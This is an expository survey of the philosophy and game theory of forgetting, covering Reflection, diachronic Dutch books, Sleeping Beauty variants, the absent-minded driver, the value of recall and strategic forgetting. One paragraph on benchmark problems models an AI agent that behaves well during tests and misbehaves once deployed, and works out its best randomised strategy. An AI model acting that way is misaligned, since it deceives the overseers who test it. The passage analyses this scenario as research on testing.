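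Titelbaum also arrives at 1/3, but he can't do so with a single model of the original story. Wilson explains that Beauty can pick out her present waking only with words such as "today", whose reference changes as time passes. Titelbaum therefore adds a sheet of coloured paper, red on one day and blue on the other, and another chance event decides the order. Beauty can then call the present day "the red paper day", which will still refer to the same day tomorrow. Anna needs only a clock, and both of Halpern's methods give her 0.8 if it shows noon and 16/17 if it shows evening.

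## Should the earlier and later selves trust each other, and can forgetting be exploited?

Before Anna forgot Carla's report about the mountain hut, she could foresee having a credence that she thought was too low, which violates Reflection. Bas van Fraassen proposed this principle in 1984. Writing Cr₀ for an agent's present credences and Cr₁ for its later ones, it is:

Cr₀(A given that Cr₁(A) = r) = r

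So if Anna supposes that she will later have credence r in a claim, her present credence on that supposition should also be r. If she doesn't know what her later credence will be, her present one should be the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely she finds each. For example, if she thinks tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave her with a credence of 0.9 or 0.3 that it will rain, her credence today should be 0.6. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes an agent who obeys Reflection as treating its future self as an expert.

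### Van Fraassen's bets

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers call the set a Dutch strategy if the agent makes the bets at different times.

Take Anna before she forgets the sailor's tip about the ferries. Her credence in a strike is 0.9, and the drug will return it to 0.5 if it works. Suppose there is only an even chance that it works, and that this has nothing to do with the strike. She violates Reflection, because even on the supposition that she will be at 0.5 tomorrow, her credence in a strike is 0.9. A bookie can offer her three bets:

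- Today she pays $90 for a ticket worth $100 if the crews strike. The bookie will refund the price if the drug fails.
- Also today, he bets her $20 at even odds that the drug will fail.
- If the drug works, he offers her $50 for the ticket once she has forgotten the tip.

Anna considers each bet fair when she makes it. If the drug works, she pays $90, wins $20 and sells the ticket for $50. If it fails, she gets her $90 back and loses the $20 side bet. She loses $20 either way, whatever the ferry crews do.

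In general, let n be Anna's present credence on the supposition that her later credence will be r, and let d be her present credence that it will be r. The bookie can then take d × (n − r) for every dollar the ticket might pay. If r is higher than n, he takes the other side of each bet. The side bet ensures that he profits even if her credence doesn't change. If Anna had been certain that the drug would work, he could have left out the side bet and taken $40.

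The argument for conditionalization is almost identical, except that its side bet is on whether a certain piece of evidence will arrive. Anyone who rejects Reflection therefore has to explain why the bets support conditionalization but not Reflection, or give up both arguments.

### Spaghetti and LSQ

The best-known counterexamples to Reflection involve agents who expect to forget or become impaired. In Talbott's example, Bill is eating spaghetti and knows he will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that he has spaghetti one night in ten. His later credence that he ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. To satisfy Reflection, he would have to be 90% sure that he is eating something else, even while looking at the plate.

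In David Christensen's example, also from 1991, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection implies that someone who is certain to take LSQ tonight should already be 99% confident that they can fly.

Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock suggested in 1994 that Reflection describes a mildly idealised person they call Rational Joe. Joe sometimes misjudges his evidence, but he expects to overestimate its force as much as he underestimates it, so his expected later credence is still the right one for him to have now. Forgetting is different because Bill knows that his later credence will be too low, with no chance of an opposite error to balance it.

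Van Fraassen (1995) responded to such cases, which he compared to Ulysses foreseeing that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. By then he was defending a more general form of the principle, with an argument that didn't rely on Dutch books.

### When a later self deserves trust

Briggs keeps Reflection but adds an escape clause. Under Qualified Reflection, an agent must treat its later self as an expert about a claim if it is certain of two things: that it will conditionalize on whatever it learns, and that whatever it learns will be true. The proof is short. If both conditions hold, the agent can only reach a later credence of r by learning some true B for which its present credence in the claim, given B, is already r. Averaging over all such Bs also gives r. (The proof assumes that the agent knows its own credences, that the things it might learn form a partition, and that it can reasonably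 be certain that conditionalization is the right rule.)

Bill doesn't meet the first condition, since nothing he might learn about tonight's dinner would justify a credence of 0.1. The traveller on the mountain path doesn't meet it either if she expects to doubt her memories inside Shangri La. Neither has to obey Reflection.

But few people are certain that they will always conditionalize, so the qualified principle rarely applies exactly. For everyone else, Briggs offers Distorted Reflection:

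Cr₀(A given that Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence that its later evidence would justify. Suppose you are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely either way. If he is going to say "heads", your later credence in heads will be 1. Your present credence in heads, given that he will say so, should be 0.9 plus half of 0.1, or 0.95, so D is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. For Bill, who is certain of his spaghetti, D is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the formula returns his credence of 1.

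This formula doesn't determine how far an agent should trust its later self. It follows from the probability axioms whatever D is, and the agent has to work out D from what it knows about its own weaknesses. But the formula does separate two reasons for expecting to change one's mind. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small university who knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and are right to. Briggs accepts that she should lower her confidence now, although many people think she should wait for the contrary evidence. If she expected to doubt her discovery only because she would lose her notes, she would have no reason to lower her confidence.

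### Incoherence and self-doubt

Anna still loses $20, so we need to know what the loss shows about her. Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because both beliefs can't be true. Someone who believes that she *has* both beliefs is self-doubting. She must be wrong about either the rain or herself, but she may well be right that she has both beliefs, and may even have good evidence for it.

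G. E. Moore noticed that "it is raining and I don't believe it" is absurd to believe but easy to suppose. His observation gives us a test for telling incoherent beliefs from beliefs that are odd only because of what they imply about the believer. If two beliefs are incoherent together, supposing both is just as incoherent, but if they are only odd in this way, we can coherently suppose both.

Briggs holds that the bets for conditionalization reveal incoherence and the bets for Reflection reveal only self-doubt. Anna's die illustrates the difference. Suppose she would now pay $33 for a ticket that pays $100 on a six, with a refund if the number is odd, and plans to value the same ticket at $50 if she hears "even". She has two prices for one ticket, and she endorses both. With the ferries, she endorses only one price, $90. Because she knows about the drug, she correctly predicts that she will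 later accept $50, but she doesn't endorse that price.

Michael Rescorla argues in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) that agents who violate Reflection aren't sure to lose, once we properly explain what a sure loss is. Van Fraassen continued the debate with him in *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023). In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023), Spohn treats van Fraassen's principle as one about learning and other changes for the better, which leaves forgetting to some other principle, such as Spohn's own reverse reflection.

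### Betting against oneself

Christensen had a simpler reason for dismissing the bets. *How to lose your memory without losing your money* (Bradley, 2024) illustrates it with someone whose credence that tomorrow will be cloudy rises from 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.5, she will pay £5 for a ticket that returns £10 if it isn't cloudy. At 0.9, she will pay £9 for a ticket that returns £11 if it is cloudy.

| | Cloudy | Not cloudy |
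|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, made at credence 0.5 | −£5 | +£5 |
| Bet 2, made at credence 0.9 | +£2 | −£9 |
| Total | −£3 | −£4 |

If two different people held the two credences, one would take Bet 1, the other would take Bet 2, and the bookie would make £3 or £4 from the pair. Nobody would conclude that either person is irrational, since people with different opinions are willing to bet against each other. Christensen concluded that a person's beliefs at different times don't have to fit together any more than different people's beliefs do, so a person isn't irrational just because a bookie can profit from the difference.

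Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or draw inferences over time if their earlier and later selves had no more in common than two strangers. But the bets in the table prove very little on their own, because someone who learns something new can lose money in the same way as someone who forgets. The change from 0.5 to 0.9 could be reasonable, for instance if the bettor looked out of the window in the morning and saw clouds. She then expects to lose £4 on Bet 1. Adding Bet 2 reduces her expected loss to £3.10, so she is right to take it, even though it turns a probable loss into a certain one.

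Bradley also asks why no industry profits from forgetful people if they are so easy to exploit. After all, the insurance industry profits from people's dislike of risk, and the gambling industry from their taste for it.

### Working out that one used to know better

Bradley answers that these losses depend on the bettor not knowing the full betting plan. In what he calls an explicit Dutch strategy, the agent knows, whenever it makes a bet, the stakes and odds of all the other bets and that each is part of a Dutch strategy. Neither learning nor forgetting exposes an agent to an explicit strategy.

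If the learner knew on Sunday that she would find Bet 2 attractive on Monday, she would know that something was about to make her confident of clouds. She would defer to her better-informed later self, raise her credence in clouds at once, and decline Bet 1.

For someone who forgets, the order is reversed. She sees a reliable forecast, raises her credence in clouds to 0.9 and takes Bet 2. She then forgets the forecast and drops to 0.5, and the bookie offers her Bet 1, telling her that it completes a Dutch strategy. She can work out that her earlier bet was on clouds, and so that she was more confident of clouds when she knew more. She should defer to her earlier self and raise her credence. Bet 1 is only just acceptable at 0.5, so she will then refuse it.

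Bradley says that she should raise her credence "to some degree", since she doesn't know exactly what it was earlier. Against a careful bookie she has to raise it quite a long way. Suppose he adds £2.90 to Bet 1 whichever way it turns out. He still profits either way, because her totals are now −£0.10 and −£1.10, but she will accept the improved bet at any credence below 0.79. She can work out how far to go from the odds of Bet 2. Only someone with a credence of at least 9/11, or about 0.82, would have taken that bet, and at 0.82 she refuses even the improved Bet 1.

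Knowing about the earlier bet therefore works like reading a note from the earlier self. Suppose the traveller inside Shangri La finds a receipt, which she knows is genuine, showing that on the way she paid $99 for a ticket worth $100 if she came by the mountains. She can infer that she did come by the mountains, because she would never have bought the ticket on the sea path. So she won't sell it for $50, even if she had lost all confidence in her memory a moment before.

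A bookie who remembers what she has forgotten, and doesn't tell her, can still take her money. But he profits from knowing more than she does, as he could with any customer. A bookie who forgets along with her doesn't know whether her credence used to be higher or lower, so he can't tell which side of the second bet to offer.

### Selves that disagree about who knows better

Explicit strategies do work against some agents. Bradley imagines someone who knows that a drug will make her confident of clouds, whatever the weather, and who will then think her earlier self was irrational. Suppose her credence in clouds is 0.5 now and she knows that she will take Bet 2 after taking the drug. By her current credence, that bet will lose her £3.50 on average. If the bookie now offers her Bet 1 with £1 added, she should accept, because it reduces her expected loss to £2.50, even though the two bets together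 guarantee a loss of £2 or £3. She makes both bets even though she knows all the details at both times.

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher had objected that an agent facing a Dutch strategy would see the loss coming and refuse the first bet. Here, refusing would help only if it stopped the bookie from offering the second bet.

The drugged self must also have forgotten taking the drug, or it would realise that its earlier credence was better. Bradley therefore prefers the example of a conversion, perhaps a religious one, in which a person neither learns nor forgets anything but starts to draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Both before and after the conversion, she thinks her current way of judging is right.

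He derives an account of coherence over time from these cases. It can't require an agent to keep the same credences, which would rule out learning, or always to conditionalize, which would rule out forgetting. He proposes that an agent's selves are coherent if they agree about which of them is better placed to judge, and the other defers. The earlier self defers to the later one when the agent expects to learn, and the later self defers to the earlier one when the agent has forgotten. An explicit Dutch strategy is possible only if neither self defers to the other.

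This makes Anna's reversion look different than it did in the betting argument. If she wakes with a credence of 0.5 in a strike and no idea that she was ever more confident, she has nothing to defer to and can stay at 0.5. If someone shows her that she paid $90 for the ticket, she should go back to about 0.9. In both cases, her earlier and later selves agree that the one who talked to the sailor knew more.

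Bradley doesn't claim that every rational agent is coherent in this sense. Someone might be certain that she is about to undergo an irrational conversion when she is actually about to learn something. Her earlier self won't defer to her later one, but she is rational at both times. Partial trust can also make an agent incoherent. In the hut story, Anna only partly trusted her remembered confidence, so her new confidence was about 0.92 instead of 16/17. A bookie could sell her a $100 ticket for about $94 and buy it back for about $92. It would be harsh to call her irrational for this small loss, since it reflects a sensible doubt about her earlier self.

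### The bet in Vat

Deference works in these examples because the later self knows whose earlier beliefs it is considering. In Vat, where you build a duplicate of yourself, it doesn't know this. Schwarz offers you a deal on Monday that costs $0.90 and pays $1 if you once went to school. You are sure you did, so you accept. By Saturday the duplicate exists, and Schwarz offers you $0.60 to give the deal back. If you have followed your evidence, as the evidentialist recommends, your credence that you are the original is about 1/2. The deal is worth about $0.50 to you, so you sell it and lose $0.30 overall.

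Telling you about the whole scheme doesn't help. The forgetful weather bettor learned from the earlier bet that she had once been more confident. You already know that the person who bought the deal on Monday was certain of having gone to school, and you agree that this person was right, but you doubt that you are that person. If you adopted Monday's belief "I went to school", you might be adopting someone else's belief about themselves. On Saturday you don't even know that selling will leave you with a loss, because if you are the duplicate you never paid the $0.90.

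Schwarz mentions he might also make Saturday's offer to the duplicate. The duplicate has the same inclinations as you, so you will both sell or both refuse. The table shows the results, assuming the duplicate has a worthless copy of the deal.

| Choice on Saturday | You | Your duplicate | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell | −$0.30 | +$0.60 | +$0.30 |
| Both refuse | +$0.10 | $0 | +$0.10 |

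If both sell, the bookie loses $0.30. Schwarz concedes that the bookie may have no guaranteed profit but doesn't think this matters. His premise is that an ideally rational agent who cares only about its own net worth wouldn't knowingly and avoidably make deals that are bound to reduce it. He argues that you have made such deals and that nothing is wrong with your goals or with how you act on your beliefs, so the fault must be in the beliefs.

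An evidentialist might answer that people who lose information often lose money too, and that this is bad luck. Schwarz replies that nothing in Vat forces you to become unsure. Anna can't recover what the sailor said, but you could have kept believing that you are the person who went to school.

That reply shows that you can avoid the loss, but whether you should want to depends on whose money you care about. If on Monday you care only about your own money, you want your Saturday self to refuse, but if you care equally about the duplicate's, you want both of you to sell. Someone who rejects the accuracy argument because it ignores the duplicate's errors can therefore reject the betting argument too.

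## How much is remembering worth, and when is forgetting better?

Anna lost $20 to the bookie because she forgot what the sailor said, but the amount depended on the bets the bookie happened to offer. Game theorists measure the value of memory more generally by comparing the best an agent can do in a situation if it remembers with the best it can do if it forgets. An agent who acts alone and always chooses the best plan never does worse by remembering. Forgetting can be better when remembering uses up resources, when an agent's selves want different things, or when other people respond to what the agent will know.

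### Perfect and imperfect recall

A decision problem can be drawn as a tree. At each branching point, either the agent or chance moves, and each path ends in a payoff. Points that the agent can't tell apart when it reaches them form an information set, and the agent has to follow the same instruction at all of them.

Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define it in terms of the agent's experience, which is the sequence of information sets it has passed through and actions it has taken. The agent has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set follow the same experience, so it can always tell its past from its present position, as in Halpern's model. It has imperfect recall if two points that follow different experiences look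 the same to it.

An agent can fail this test by forgetting something it saw, as the traveller to Shangri La might forget how the coin landed, or by forgetting something it did. It can also fail in a stranger way, by being unable to tell whether it has been at the same point before. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness. An example is someone holding a bottle of pills who can't remember whether she has already taken today's. Theorists often exclude such cases. For example, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that players always know how many actions have been played, which lets them distinguish an earlier point on a path from a later one.

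Imperfect recall can occur even with a good memory. A driver might picture every junction perfectly and still be unable to tell that this one is the seventeenth. In 1957 John Isbell treated the decision maker as an organisation whose members share interests but act at different times and can't tell one another everything, which makes it formally the same as one forgetful person.

### The absent-minded driver

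Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he can't turn back and has to sleep in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, he can't leave himself a note, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

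He would like to pass the first exit and take the second, but he can't follow that plan. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up in the motel with probability p², so his plan is worth:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. A driver who could tell the exits apart would get 4. (The randomness helps only because he is absentminded. Isbell proved that without absentmindedness, some plan that leaves nothing to chance always does at least as well as any random one.)

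Suppose he adopts the best plan, drives off and comes to an exit. He always knew he would come to one, and he wants the same things he wanted in the bar, so he seems to have no reason to change his plan. But he can now ask which exit this is. If he made the trip many times, he would face the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so his credence that this is the first should be 0.6. If it is the first, continuing with probability p from here on is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If it is the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. He therefore values each plan at:

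0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

| Probability of continuing | Value in the bar | Value at an exit, if he could reset the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the road, he seems to do best by continuing with probability 1/3, although that plan was worth only 1 when judged from the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because neither his information nor his preferences have changed.

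The new plan also undermines the belief that led him to it. His credence of 0.6 assumed that he had been continuing with probability 2/3. If he had been continuing with probability 1/3, his credence that this is the first exit should be 3/4, and the same calculation would recommend continuing with probability 1/2. He can stop revising only if he continues with probability 4/9, a plan that has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when evaluated from the bar. Bart Lipman described an approach that leads to this answer.

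Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. In their view, the driver at an exit decides only what to do there. He can't change what he does at the other exit, so he should treat that as fixed. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and his credence that this is the first is 0.6. If he exits now, he expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues and this is the second exit, he gets 1. If it is the first, he will continue again with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3, for an average of 2. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 as well. He has no reason to prefer either action, so he may as well follow the plan, and 2/3 is the only probability for which this holds.

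Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, surveyed the replies to their example and weren't persuaded. They ask why the driver should assume that changing his mind at one exit has no bearing on what he does at the other, when his circumstances there will be identical. They also insist that the example is most puzzling when he can't randomise, and Aumann and colleagues' approach doesn't resolve that version. His best plan is then always to continue, so when he reaches an exit he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 2, even if he holds his choice at the other exit fixed.

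The dispute is about what the driver controls. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine that a computer program makes his choice at each exit, and that he can replace it with one that will govern every exit from then on. The only program he would never want to replace continues with probability 4/9. Aumann and colleagues describe a driver who can choose only whether to turn at the exit he is at now. In both cases, continuing with probability 2/3 is still the best plan to make in the bar, and a driver who could bind himself to it would do so.

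Even a driver who sticks to the plan will value it at 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at an exit. He would give up the trip for 1.5 in the bar, but refuse the same offer at an exit. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern traced this change to two ways of counting, which people also disagree about in the Sleeping Beauty problem. If the driver counts each possible journey once for every exit it reaches, he gets 1.6, but if he counts each journey only once, the value stays at 4/3.

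*The Forgetful Passenger*, also by Aumann, Hart and Perry, gives a simpler example of how losing one's place can change a choice. A passenger can buy a $30 lottery ticket at the start of a journey and, half the time, another at a later stop. Each ticket pays $100 if he ends up at a particular destination. The probability of that is 1/4 at the start and 1/2 at the later stop, so the first ticket loses $5 on average and the second gains $20. A passenger who knows where he is should buy only the second. One who can't tell the stops apart should buy a ticket whenever he can, since his expected gain is −$5 + 1/2 × $20 = $5. Remembering where he is would double that to $10.

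### The value of recall

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures the value of remembering by dividing an agent's payoff with perfect recall by its payoff without it. For the driver, this ratio is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3.

The value of recall measures only the gain from giving an agent back what it once knew or did. In one example, a player's best plan is worth 2/3 with imperfect recall and 3/2 with perfect recall. If the player could also see a chance event that it never observed in the original game, it would get 2. The value of recall is 3/2 ÷ 2/3 = 2.25, and the further increase to 2 doesn't count because it comes from learning something new.

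Since the measure is a ratio, it changes when the same amount is added to every payoff. If we added 10 to each of the driver's payoffs, he should still do the same things, but the value of recall would fall from 3 to about 1.24. The measure is more useful for comparing how much harm different kinds of forgetting can do than for working out how much a particular driver should give up for a better memory.

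There is no upper limit on how many times better an agent can do with perfect recall than without it. Suppose Lenny gets 1 if he presses a left button five times and then a right button five times, and nothing if he makes a mistake. With perfect recall he always succeeds. If his memory resets after every press, the best he can do is choose a button at random each time, which succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. Adding one more left press and one more right press to the task makes the advantage of perfect recall four times as large.

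Berker and colleagues prove that, for an agent acting alone, forgetting can reduce the value of the best plan only through absentmindedness or chance. Their bound for absentmindedness depends on how hard it is to reach the best outcome by acting randomly. To get home, the driver has to continue at the first exit and turn off at the second, but he can't tell them apart. If he turns off with probability 1/2 at each exit, he gets home with probability 1/4, so perfect recall can multiply his payoff by at most 4. The actual figure is 3 because reaching the motel also has a payoff.

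Chance matters because the agent may see a random outcome that it needs to remember later. Suppose Dory sees the roll of a die and has to name the number twice, but forgets the roll after naming it once. She gets 1 if both answers are right. Her second answer is a guess, so her best plan is worth 1/6 and the value of recall is 6. Without absentmindedness, the value of recall can't exceed a measure of how many ways chance can branch, which is 6 for a single die. If an agent faces both absentmindedness and chance, the two bounds multiply.

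Without absentmindedness or chance, the value of recall is 1. The agent can decide everything at the start and loses nothing by later forgetting what it did, because it only has to follow the next instruction.

Dory doesn't need her whole past either. Remembering one number would be enough. Piccione and Rubinstein make a similar point about an officer who can see a battlefield and can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery, but can still tell them whether to fire. Likewise, a person who can't memorise a long report may still remember what to do based on it. However, Berker and colleagues prove that choosing which memories to restore when only some can be restored is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

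### Computing plans for forgetful agents

Finding the best plan is also NP-hard for an agent with imperfect recall, even if it acts alone. The driver only had to find the highest point of 4p − 3p², which is easy. Larger problems produce formulas with thousands of variables and many peaks.

Most practical methods therefore start from some plan and improve it in small steps until no small change helps. Researchers call a plan where these methods stop a CDT equilibrium, after causal decision theory. It passes the same test that Aumann and colleagues gave the driver, which is that the agent can't gain by changing what it does on one occasion while keeping its other choices fixed. The driver has only one such plan, and it is the best one, but in other problems a bad plan can pass too. For example, an agent may avoid a profitable route because it would act foolishly later on that route, and have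 no reason to correct the foolish action because it never goes there. In one of Berker and colleagues' examples, perfect recall creates a trap of this kind, which an agent that always found the best plan would avoid.

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced the first set of benchmark problems for this subject and tested several methods on 61 of them. Some of the problems are randomly generated trees. In others, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates. It remembers the ones it finds, but privacy rules require it to forget anyone unsuitable.

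The remaining problems are about testing an AI agent in simulation. The test only works if the agent can't distinguish it from reality, so the agent must also forget whether it has already been tested. Suppose an agent faces two tests and is then deployed. If it misbehaves in a test, it gets 0. Once deployed, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. With perfect recall, it would pass both tests, then misbehave and get 10. If it can't tell the three occasions apart and behaves well with probability c on each, its expected payoff is c²(10 − 9c). The best c is 20/27, or about 0.74, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.8. The agent then misbehaves after deployment only about 14% of the time, because it usually either fails a test or behaves well throughout. The tester therefore benefits from the agent's forgetting, even though the agent would much rather remember.

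The researchers compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, with methods that improve a plan step by step. Two of these, gradient descent and AMSGrad, are standard tools in machine learning. The others belong to a family called regret matching, which had mostly been used for two-player games such as poker. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better the agent would have done by taking it, and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. The table includes RM+, a variant that resets negative totals to zero.

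| Method | Finished | Found the best value of any method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| RM+ | 90% | 70% |

RM+ did well without tuning, whereas the results for gradient descent and AMSGrad are each the best from several settings. On a simulation problem with about four million nodes, RM+ took 7 minutes, AMSGrad 21 and gradient descent 45. AMSGrad finished more often overall, but sometimes with a worse plan. On one large search problem, AMSGrad stopped after 23 minutes at a value of 15.87, while RM+ took over three hours and reached 16.36.

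Gurobi finished on some of the problems reported in detail, and on those the other methods found equally good plans in far less time. But those problems were fairly small, and Tewolde and colleagues also construct a problem where both gradient descent and regret matching end up with an arbitrarily bad plan.

### Giving up one piece of information for another

The argument that Anna should want to keep her credence in a strike assumed that keeping it had no downside and wouldn't stop her from learning anything else. In *Don't Stop Believing*, Carr considers someone who has to forget one thing to learn another.

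A coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads three-quarters of the time. You see how it lands, and a colleague learns whether it is biased. You have a machine that can replace your credences with your colleague's. If you use the machine, you will learn whether the coin is biased but no longer know how it landed.

Suppose the coin landed heads, so your credence that it is biased is now 3/5. Your expected Brier penalty, summed over the four combinations of coin and result, is 0.48 if you keep your credences and 0.275 if you take your colleague's, so you should swap. If the coin had landed tails, your expected penalty would be about 0.44 if you kept your credences and about 0.71 if you swapped, so you should keep yours. Heads is weak evidence about the coin, since either kind could easily land that way, but tails is good evidence that it is fair.

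As with Anna's call to the ferry company, you can expect to gain because you don't know in advance which credences you will end up with. But Anna could call without forgetting anything. You would prefer to know both facts about the coin, which would make your penalty 0, and you give one up only because you can't use the machine without losing it.

If you remember choosing to swap, and remember that you would have refused after tails, you can still infer that the coin landed heads. The trade leaves you worse off only if the machine also removes your memory of the choice, or at least your ability to reason from it.

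Carr sees two possible responses. We could keep the strict rule that an ideal agent changes its credences only in response to new evidence, and say that using the machine may be sensible but isn't a rational way to form beliefs. Or we could allow any change that maximises expected accuracy. She doesn't choose between them, and suspects that such trades occur only in science fiction, except perhaps when people clear their minds of clutter.

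An agent may also accept less accuracy now in return for more later. In *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, Ye imagines that God will tell you which of two equally likely worlds is actual if you first change your credences from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3. Over the two periods, your total expected Brier penalty is 1 if you refuse and 5/9 if you accept, because you lose a little accuracy in the first period but have perfect accuracy in the second. The example doesn't involve forgetting, but as in Schwarz's story about the moon and cheese, the most accurate belief today may not be the best one to have if it affects what you believe later.

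### When remembering is costly

Remembering more precisely also takes more resources. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2020) models a forecaster who faces this constraint. She watches a quantity that fluctuates around an average she doesn't know. She sees its current value exactly but knows its past only through a noisy record. Each new record is a noisy copy of the previous record and the latest observation, so she can't recover anything lost at an earlier step.

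She can make each copy as precise as she likes, but she incurs a penalty that rises with the mutual information between the copy and the original, a measure of how much one can learn about the original from the copy. She chooses the way of remembering that minimises the squared error in her estimate of the average plus the memory penalty.

She does best with an imprecise memory. Small errors harm her very little, just as a small drift in credence harmed Anna very little, and an exact record of a continuous quantity would require unlimited information.

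If remembering took no resources, she would eventually learn the average almost perfectly. Because it does, her estimate never settles, however long she watches, and she gives recent observations too much weight. This bias is strongest when successive values are nearly unrelated. In a laboratory experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, people likewise overreacted most to a series that was pure noise. This doesn't prove that people have the best possible memory for the task, since a cruder memory could also make them overreact. But forgetting can cause predictable mistakes even in someone who correctly uses everything she still remembers.

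In *The Epistemology of Forgetting*, Michaelian (2010) defends forgetting even though he thinks human long-term memory has practically unlimited room. He thinks most of what we forget is still stored but inaccessible. The more memories we can access, the longer it takes to search them, pick out the relevant ones, and deal with the further thoughts they trigger. A good memory has to be quick as well as reliable, so we should lose access to what we no longer need. Forgetting can even make memory more reliable, if we tend to lose inaccurate records sooner than accurate ones.

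Michaelian concludes that ordinary forgetting comes close to a virtue, midway between the vices of forgetting too much and remembering too much. His example of remembering too much is a woman known as AJ, whose case Parker and colleagues described in 2006. Given a date, she could say in detail what had happened to her that day. Her memory gave her no apparent advantage in her studies or on intelligence tests, and she spent much of her time recalling the past.

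A single case as unusual as AJ's can't settle how much people ought to remember. She couldn't stop recalling things, and someone with the same memories who could ignore them might be better off. Michaelian replies that most of what such a person could recall would still be trivial. His argument is strongest against considering beliefs one at a time. Anna had good reason to keep her credence in a strike when that was the only belief at stake, but she may have no reason to keep it accessible for the next forty years if it will slow her down whenever she thinks about ferries.

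### Selves that want different things

So far, the earlier and later selves have had the same goals. In 2002, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modeled a person whose selves have different goals, because the later self gives too much weight to the immediate burden of making an effort. The earlier self may then want the later self to be overconfident.

Suppose a student can apply for a prize worth 10 to her, and the effort of applying has a disutility of 4. Today she thinks applying is worthwhile if her chance of winning is above 0.4. But she knows that next week, with the work in front of her, she will value the prize at only half as much and will apply only if she thinks her chance is above 0.8. She has just read a discouraging review that lowered her credence from 0.9 to 0.7. By her present standards she should still apply, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3. She will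 give up if she remembers the review but apply if she forgets it, so she would like to forget it, even though she considers it accurate.

The preference for retention fails here because the later self will act on an accurate belief in a way the earlier self doesn't want. The student would have no reason to forget if she could commit to applying, for example by promising to pay a friend a large sum if she doesn't.

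The method also works less well if she knows she uses it. A person who habitually forgets bad reviews should be suspicious when she can remember only good ones, just as Anna could infer from a missing memory that Carla had said the hut was open. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the later self takes this habit into account, so the earlier self can't make her believe whatever would be most useful.

### Forgetting as a commitment

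An agent may also want to forget because of how other people will respond. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, including ones the taker hasn't formed yet. Other players can see that someone has taken it. The pill can be valuable even though it gives its taker no new information and doesn't change any payoff.

One of their examples, credited to Wei Dai, is a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day and values it equally on both. The shopkeeper knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. If the customer buys on the first day, the shopkeeper will learn that the customer can afford to pay more, and will raise the price. A customer who foresees this may refuse to buy on the first day.

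In equilibrium, the shopkeeper charges $0.30 on the first day, and only customers who value the item at $0.60 or more buy it. On the second day she charges $0.60 to a customer who bought and $0.30 to one who didn't. Her expected revenue is 0.4 × $0.90 + 0.3 × $0.30 = $0.45. If she takes the pill and forgets that she has seen the customer before, he has no reason to hide how much he values the item. She can charge $0.50 on both days and expects to earn $0.50 in total.

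Remembering the first sale would help the shopkeeper set the second price if the customer hadn't expected her to remember it. The argument for retention assumes that everything else stays fixed while the agent compares what it might later believe, so it fails when other people choose their actions based on what the agent will know. The shopkeeper's earlier and later selves are also in conflict again, because on the second day she would be glad to recall that her customer had bought at $0.30. Schlegel and Sun describe her as betrayed by her future self.

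She earns an extra $0.05, but the customer's expected benefit over the two days falls by about $0.08, from about $0.33 to $0.25. In other cases, forgetting benefits both sides. Someone selling information has to reveal it before a buyer can judge it, and a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. If the buyer can promise to forget whatever he decides not to buy, the seller can safely show it to him.

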